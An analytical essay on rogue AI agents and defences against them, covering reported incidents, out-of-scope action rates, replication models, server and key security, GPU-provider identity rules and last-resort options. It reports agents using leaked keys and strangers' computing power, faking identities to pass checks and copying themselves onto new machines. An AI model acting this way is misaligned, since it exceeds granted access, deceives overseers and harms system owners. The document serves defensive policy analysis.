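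Nobody reports that these agents were seeking computing power, but if the maintainer had accepted the code, it might have run on the machines of people who used the software. The agents also used fake identities to get past a step at which OpenAI's agents apparently failed. But signing up for a free service is much easier than passing a GPU provider's identity check, so the case is weak evidence about whether agents could rent machines under false names.

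### How far a few disclosed cases can be generalised

AISI's case is unusual because the total number of runs is known. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. AISI tested seven models, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 must therefore have acted out of scope in at least eight runs, out of about 17 if AISI divided the runs evenly among the models. The 8% average is therefore a poor estimate of any one model's rate.

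In OpenAI's tests, roughly 1% to 6% of the agents used the message board (about 1,200 out of tens of thousands). Both sets of tests reduced the usual safeguards and gave the agents very hard problems, so neither rate applies to ordinary use. OpenAI later found that running models with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But companies run far more agents for customers than for tests. If a hundred times as many agents met similarly impossible tasks, the expected number of incidents would be about the same.

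The cases that become public are also a biased sample. Hugging Face noticed its intruders because they were conspicuous, and OpenAI's staff had seen signs of the behaviour as early as late May without understanding them. An agent that quietly ran a small job on a forgotten server might never appear in a report. Companies also choose what to reveal. METR let the four developers in its review withdraw silently before approving the release of non-public information, and let them redact what they had shared.

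Publicity about these incidents may make later disclosures less complete. Schneier asked why the authorities were not prosecuting OpenAI under US computer crime law, which is a fair question, but one that other companies' lawyers will have noticed. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated further, ideally by independent researchers. Researchers could use these logs to estimate how often agents try to use access keys and machines they have not been given, which they cannot do from a few dramatic cases.

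Still, one well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something doesn't happen. The July incident shows that agents will use unsecured computing power and leaked keys without being told to, and that both the machine's owner and the agents' developer may not notice for days. There is no comparable case of an agent running its own weights on a stranger's GPUs. Agents have so far been poor at stealth, so a large population of such agents would probably have been discovered by now, but a few copies on unmonitored machines might not have been.

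## What securing servers, keys and GPU providers would achieve

Existing methods could secure most of the machines and keys described so far. Some reduce what an agent can find, while others speed up the removal of running copies. Both help to prevent an agent from meeting the persistence condition, which requires new copies to appear faster than people remove old ones. Past clean-ups of other internet hazards suggest that such measures work well when a few companies can carry them out, but poorly when thousands of separate owners have to act.

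### Passwords by default

Ollama's maintainers could remove much of the exposure in the internet scans by making the program require a password whenever its owner opens it to a network. Roughly 11,000 to 12,000 genuine servers currently have no password. The new default would mainly affect new installations, so the number of open servers would fall slowly, but fewer new ones would appear right away, which matters more in the long run.

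The database program MongoDB is a discouraging precedent. In 2015 John Matherly, who founded the scanning company Shodan, counted nearly 30,000 MongoDB databases open to the internet without a password. By the end of 2017, new installations accepted connections only from their own computer unless the owner changed a setting. Yet ZDNet reported in July 2020 that an extortionist had left ransom notes in 22,900 open databases, nearly half of all the MongoDB databases then reachable. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, and exposure might have been much worse without the new default.

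Ollama already has the safeguard that MongoDB adopted, but owners turn it off to use their models from other computers. A compulsory password would let them do that safely, so it should achieve more than MongoDB's change did. Some owners would still choose a weak password or find a way to disable the password requirement.

The law does little to secure servers. Since April 2024, Britain has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices such as cameras and routers, but the ban doesn't require a free program on somebody's server to have a password.

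### Finding and revoking leaked keys

A leaked key becomes useless once its issuer revokes it. GitHub scans public code for recognisable keys and reports them to the issuers, and since early 2024 it has by default stopped programmers from publishing many kinds of key. But GitGuardian found more leaked keys on GitHub in 2025 than in 2024. Many types of key have no recognisable format, and keys also leak in places that GitHub can't scan. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists security failures from late 2026, including those of two software companies, Railway and OpenCode, that lost their users' keys.

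The slowest step is usually the owner's response, which can take years even after a warning. An issuer that revoked every key it found in public would avoid this delay, but would sometimes break a customer's product without notice. Hugging Face could have revoked the 14 leaked keys before the July incident without anybody's help, since it had issued them and hosted the dataset that contained them.

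Spending caps would limit the damage from keys that nobody finds, but mainly for small customers. A cap at twice the Mexican startup's normal bill would have cut its loss from $82,314 to $360, enough to run one agent for about 15 days at $1 an hour. For a company that spends $1 million a month on AI, the same rule would allow enough extra spending to run more than a thousand agents, so it would do almost nothing to stop one from hiding in the company's bill.

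### Telling owners about exposed machines

Anyone who scans the internet can also write to the owners of the machines they find. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) tested whether this helps, using a severe flaw in widely used encryption software. The researchers found about 150,000 machines that still had the flaw weeks after it became public, and wrote to some of the operators before the others. About 40% of the operators in the first group took action, compared with 27% of those not yet contacted, so the message prompted about one operator in eight to act.

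In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues compared ways of writing to operators about other weaknesses. Detailed messages sent directly to the network's own contacts worked best, but most recipients still did nothing, and reminders did not help.

*Exit from Hell?* (Kührer, Hupperich and colleagues, 2014) describes a far more successful campaign. Criminals were using badly configured time servers, which computers consult to set their clocks, to flood websites with traffic. The researchers worked with equipment makers, network operators and national response teams, and the number of vulnerable servers fell by more than 92% within months. The floods were in the news and cost network operators money, so the people who could fix the problem had good reasons to do so.

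The worst result comes from home computers. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) studied Conficker, a worm that had infected millions of Windows machines. Nearly a million were still infected six years after defenders cut the worm's creators off from them. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but the centres had no visible effect.

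If a campaign to secure Ollama servers went as well as the one about time servers, it would reduce 12,000 open servers to fewer than 1,000. If it went like the Heartbleed messages, it would close about 1,500 and leave more than 10,000. The outcome would probably be closer to the Heartbleed result, because many exposed Ollama servers are on home connections and an open one rarely harms its network operator. Servers at small cloud companies, which are among the most persistent, are more promising targets, because the company can email its customer and disconnect the machine if the customer doesn't reply.

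### What remains after a takedown

The closest precedent for removing a population of rogue agents is the takedown of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers under one controller. In October 2020, Microsoft and its partners tried to disable the servers that controlled a botnet called TrickBot. Within about a week, Microsoft reported that it had disabled 120 of the 128 servers it had identified, or 94%, but the botnet survived.

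Police forces in eight countries took down another botnet, Emotet, more thoroughly in January 2021. They seized its control servers and later used them to remove the program from infected computers. Emotet returned about ten months later, in November 2021, when new copies arrived through machines that TrickBot still controlled.

This supports the objection that one unsecured remnant is enough for a rogue population to start again. KRDO reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar point about cyberattacks in August 2026, saying that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time. But the remnant that revived Emotet was a working criminal business with staff and money. A few copies of an AI model on forgotten servers would find it harder to recover, at least while human operators are better than the agents at planning a comeback.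 The ten months without Emotet were also a benefit in themselves.

### Stronger security at neoclouds

Neoclouds are companies smaller than Amazon or Google that mainly rent out GPUs. *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs*, a blog post by the software company MindStudio, describes a 2026 warning from Sutskever, who co-founded the AI company Safe Superintelligence and was previously OpenAI's chief scientist. He predicted that the next agents to go rogue successfully would try to take over a neocloud and run more copies of themselves on it. He urged neoclouds to strengthen their security substantially and asked companies with AI models that are good at security to help them.

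The prediction makes sense given the hardware. The scans suggested that only one to four of the world's exposed Ollama servers were running a trillion-parameter model. A neocloud with 10,000 GPUs has 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each, so an agent that quietly took over 1% of them would have about a dozen suitable machines, all in one place and already set up for AI work.

Some evidence suggests that security at neoclouds is uneven. Hillier, in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the research firm SemiAnalysis on a "long tail" of neoclouds without basic security certificates, and argues that companies competing mostly on price have little left to spend on managing risk. MindStudio says many AI startups have recently moved into the neocloud business after trying something else. Nanos and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, list recent breaches at Lightning AI, which rents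 out GPUs, and at Fireworks, which runs models for other companies. The Fireworks breach affected its customers Cursor, Notion and Uber. However, a company can lack a certificate without being easy to break into, or have one and still have poor security.

Sutskever's prediction also depends on agents wanting to run more copies of themselves and being able to. Those in the July incident showed no interest in doing so, and an agent built on a closed model would first need the model's weights. Still, the remedy has an advantage over passwords and notifications because a fairly small number of companies could carry it out. Their large customers could also insist on it, since the same weaknesses expose customers' data and models to ordinary thieves.

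### Detecting unauthorised models

A company that rents out GPUs usually can't read what its customers' models are writing, but it can see how busy each GPU is, how much data moves in and out, and who is paying. A busy GPU on a server that nobody has rented is an obvious warning sign. If an agent has hijacked a server that a customer is renting, the customer may be the only one who can tell that the work is unauthorised.

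Even imperfect detection could stop a population from growing. In the earlier example, each copy set up a new one every ten days and lasted twenty days, so it left two descendants on average. If monitoring caught a share $q$ of new copies before they could reproduce, the average would fall to

$$2(1 - q)$$

and the population would shrink once $q$ exceeded one half. Monitoring doesn't have to catch every copy, provided that the copies it misses are no better at spreading than the ones it catches.

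A provider's response time also matters. In Palisade's experiment, each hop to a new machine took about 54 minutes. MindStudio reports that OpenAI now automatically shuts down activity by its own models that sets off a severe alert, unless a person clears the alert within 30 minutes. A cloud company with the same rule could stop a copy like Palisade's before its next hop, if the copy set off an alert at once.

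False alarms are the main obstacle. If a provider ran 10,000 legitimate AI jobs a day and its monitoring wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would have 100 false alarms a day. An automatic shutdown would interrupt any paying customer whose alarm nobody reviewed in time. OpenAI can interrupt its own research more easily than a cloud company can interrupt a customer's.

Developers' best monitoring relies on reading a model's reasoning, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks this method is becoming less reliable. According to CybersecAsia's *As more AI agents go rogue* (2026), he warned that people have less and less time to improve the security of critical infrastructure before agents become superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. If he is right about monitoring, cloud companies' measurements of power, traffic and payment would remain useful, because they don't depend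 on whether a model reasons in readable text.

### Do the rules make GPU providers identify their users?

Know-your-customer rules require a provider to verify who is renting its machines. Banks have done such checks for decades. GPU providers in the United States face a growing set of similar rules, but these exist to keep computing power from China and a few other countries.

The most important measure is a rule on remote use of chips that took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that US export controls previously restricted shipments of advanced chips but did not stop data centres abroad from renting them out remotely to customers in restricted countries. The government had taken the position in 2009 that the controls did not cover such remote use, and confirmed it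 in 2014. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, describes the new rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as a way to stop customers from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence on their customers". They must look in particular for direct or indirect ownership by anyone in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. So a provider has to find out where a corporate customer's headquarters and parent company are. The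 rule's summary does not describe a general duty to verify every user's identity, and it does not mention AI agents that rent machines for themselves.

The size threshold makes the rule even less relevant to a small rogue population. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the licence requirement applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from the listed countries. The measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, manages about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the threshold is

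$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{989 \times 16} \approx 758$$

The rule's threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight GPUs each. Renting that many would cost about $36,000 a day at $2 per GPU-hour. An agent that needed only one server would be far below the threshold. Even if the rule applied to the rogue agents in METR's scenario, they could stay below the threshold by spreading their 11,400 GPUs over sixteen unconnected data centres.

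Other rules have a similar purpose. When the US government began to consider licences for certain chips for China in January 2026, it required the companies receiving them to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes a pattern of imposing such conditions on individual countries and deals. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security had told cloud companies in its *AI Diffusion Rule* to treat certain foreign customers' requests for help training large models as a warning sign. The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

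Two proposals are broader. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which aims to extend export controls to rented computing power. A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would make US cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers. This rule is much closer to the safeguard needed against rogue agents, although an agent posing as an American customer would escape it.

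Identity checks would probably stop some agents, as the simulated check in RepliBench did. But image generators, which could help an agent pass such checks, have improved since then. An agent could also pay a person to sign up for it, or take over the account of a customer who had already passed. Identity checks also wouldn't stop an agent from running on hijacked machines.

### If the agent can pay rent

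The cryptocurrency investor Haseeb Qureshi has pointed out that securing servers would not stop a rogue agent from renting computing power. Some online markets rent out GPUs for cryptocurrency and do not ask who the customer is. An agent with money could use them more or less legally and would not need to break into a neocloud. METR had also concluded that rogue agents could probably rent most of what they needed.

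How much this objection matters depends on whether agents rent machines when they can't hijack them. In this example, the copying and removal rates are the same as before, and the population starts with ten copies. Each copy that tries to reproduce looks for an unsecured machine and, if it finds none, tries to rent one. The search always succeeds with the full supply of unsecured machines and succeeds half the time with half the supply.

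| Unsecured machines | Renting | Growth per day | Average number of copies after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full supply | Impossible | 5% | 900 |
| Half | Impossible | 0% | 10 |
| Full supply | Possible | 5% | 900 |
| Half | Possible | 5% | 900 |
| Half | Checks stop half of the attempts | 2.5% | 95 |

If agents can't rent computing power, halving the unsecured supply stops their population from growing. Its survival would then depend on chance, and it would more likely than not die out within a year. If agents can rent freely, halving the supply doesn't slow growth, but half of the 900 copies would have to pay for their computing power. At $1 an hour each, that comes to $10,800 a day. A population that couldn't earn this would be in the same position as agents that can't rent.

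The last row suggests that identity checks and secured servers achieve more together than separately. In this example, the checks would achieve nothing with the full supply of free machines, because agents would never need to rent. Securing half the machines would also achieve nothing without the checks, but the two measures together would cut the population by almost 90%. Some real agents would prefer to rent even when free machines were available, so the effects would be less clear-cut, but the measures should still reinforce each other as long as agents can switch between renting and using free machines.

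An agent that has just escaped is in a different position because it has no money yet. If search and detection took as long on average as they did in the July incident, halving the number of usable machines would double the average search to 64 hours, but would reduce the agent's chance of finding a machine before the developer noticed only from 90% to 81%. If the developer noticed within a day on average, the same halving would reduce the chance from 43% to 27%, so delaying an agent is most useful when somebody is looking for it in the meantime.

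Pushing agents towards renting computing power also makes them easier to trace. A rented machine comes with an account, a payment and a provider that can switch it off. Cryptocurrency hides names, but many of its transactions are on a public ledger that investigators can follow. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their key needs was to work out where the attack came from, which Hugging Face also found difficult in July.

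### Would the effort do more good elsewhere?

Critics of this approach can argue that it protects against a full escape, which is still hypothetical. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, points out that no full escape has happened, although AI agents have already broken out of test environments and into other people's systems. The developer of a closed model can guard one set of weights far more easily than the world can secure thousands of servers, so an hour spent protecting weights probably does more to prevent a full escape than an hour spent writing to the owners of home computers.

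Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the July incident, would put more effort into shaping agents' motives. She told Axios in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". She argues that developers can strengthen those environments, but within six months they will have much more capable agents, which will look for new holes if their motives are the same. She wants a science of training and minimum standards that leave models with no motive to cheat. Her argument is about developers' own systems, but it applies even more strongly to the rest of the internet, where most system owners are less skilled and less attentive than OpenAI.

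These are good arguments against relying on secured servers alone, but weaker arguments against securing them. Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* treats limiting what an AI system can do as one part of preventing rogue behaviour, alongside shaping its motives. If either fails, the other may still help. Protecting weights is no use for an open-weight model. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out, however, that defences that worked against a harmful AI system would work no matter who had built it or why it was causing harm, so they would also cover open models and models that people deliberately misuse. The post discusses defences strong enough to stop a superintelligence, which would have to be much stronger than a password on a model server.

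The work also draws on different people, since alignment researchers would not normally change Ollama's default settings or separate a neocloud's customers from each other. Money for security is limited, but much of it comes from companies protecting themselves against theft.

For those companies, the risk from ordinary criminals is reason enough to act. More than 100 organisations made a similar case on 27 August 2026 in an open letter, "A call for collective action on cyber defense" (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter*). The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business (Sabin, 2026, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*). They blame long-standing problems such as misconfigured systems, excessive permissions, unpatched software and weak authentication, much the same failings that leave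 AI servers open to strangers. They ask every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses, and leading AI companies to give defenders their best models during major incidents.

The letter is mostly about protecting hospitals, water plants and power grids from people who attack with AI, so it only indirectly supports the idea that securing computing power would hold back rogue agents. It also contains no timetable or promise of money, as 吕 (2026) notes in *百余家科技巨头联名警告*, a report from the Chinese business news service Yicai. Several signatories run large clouds or issue keys to AI services, so they could act on the letter immediately.

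Warnings about rogue agents have also become more common. The Associated Press' *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reported in September that researchers and other experts increasingly find it plausible that an AI system could break away and pursue its own agenda. In November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei warned that rogue agents could take over the internet, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). These statements show the worry is now mainstream but add little evidence about which defences would work.

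### Stopping a rogue AI that has already spread

The alternatives become much worse once a dangerous AI system is running all over the world. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures the United States might take alone and at short notice. It considers them only for an AI that threatens humanity or the survival of the US government, a far more serious case than a few hundred copies running on stolen computing power.

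One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Even then the computers might survive, since a windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold and large data centres may be similarly shielded. The explosions would also cripple the power grid that people need to respond, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of a war.

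Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies to spread and coordinate. But the network has no central switch, and a partial shutdown would disrupt essential services while leaving some routes open. A shutdown also wouldn't stop a copy already running on its own GPU, because the copy needs no connection to reason. The third option is to release other AI programs to hunt the rogue one or hinder it. Vermeer considers this more targeted but speculative, partly because people might lose control of those programs too.

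Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together before a crisis. His paper leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which would do far less damage but require knowing where the AI is running. For the pulses, he assumes there would be enough weapons to hit a short list of places, such as all of one nation's data centres, while a global effect would probably take hundreds. Unmonitored GPUs and anonymous rentals lengthen the list of places to search. Owners and providers can shorten it cheaply now, whereas in an emergency they might have only days to find machines that nobody had tracked for years.
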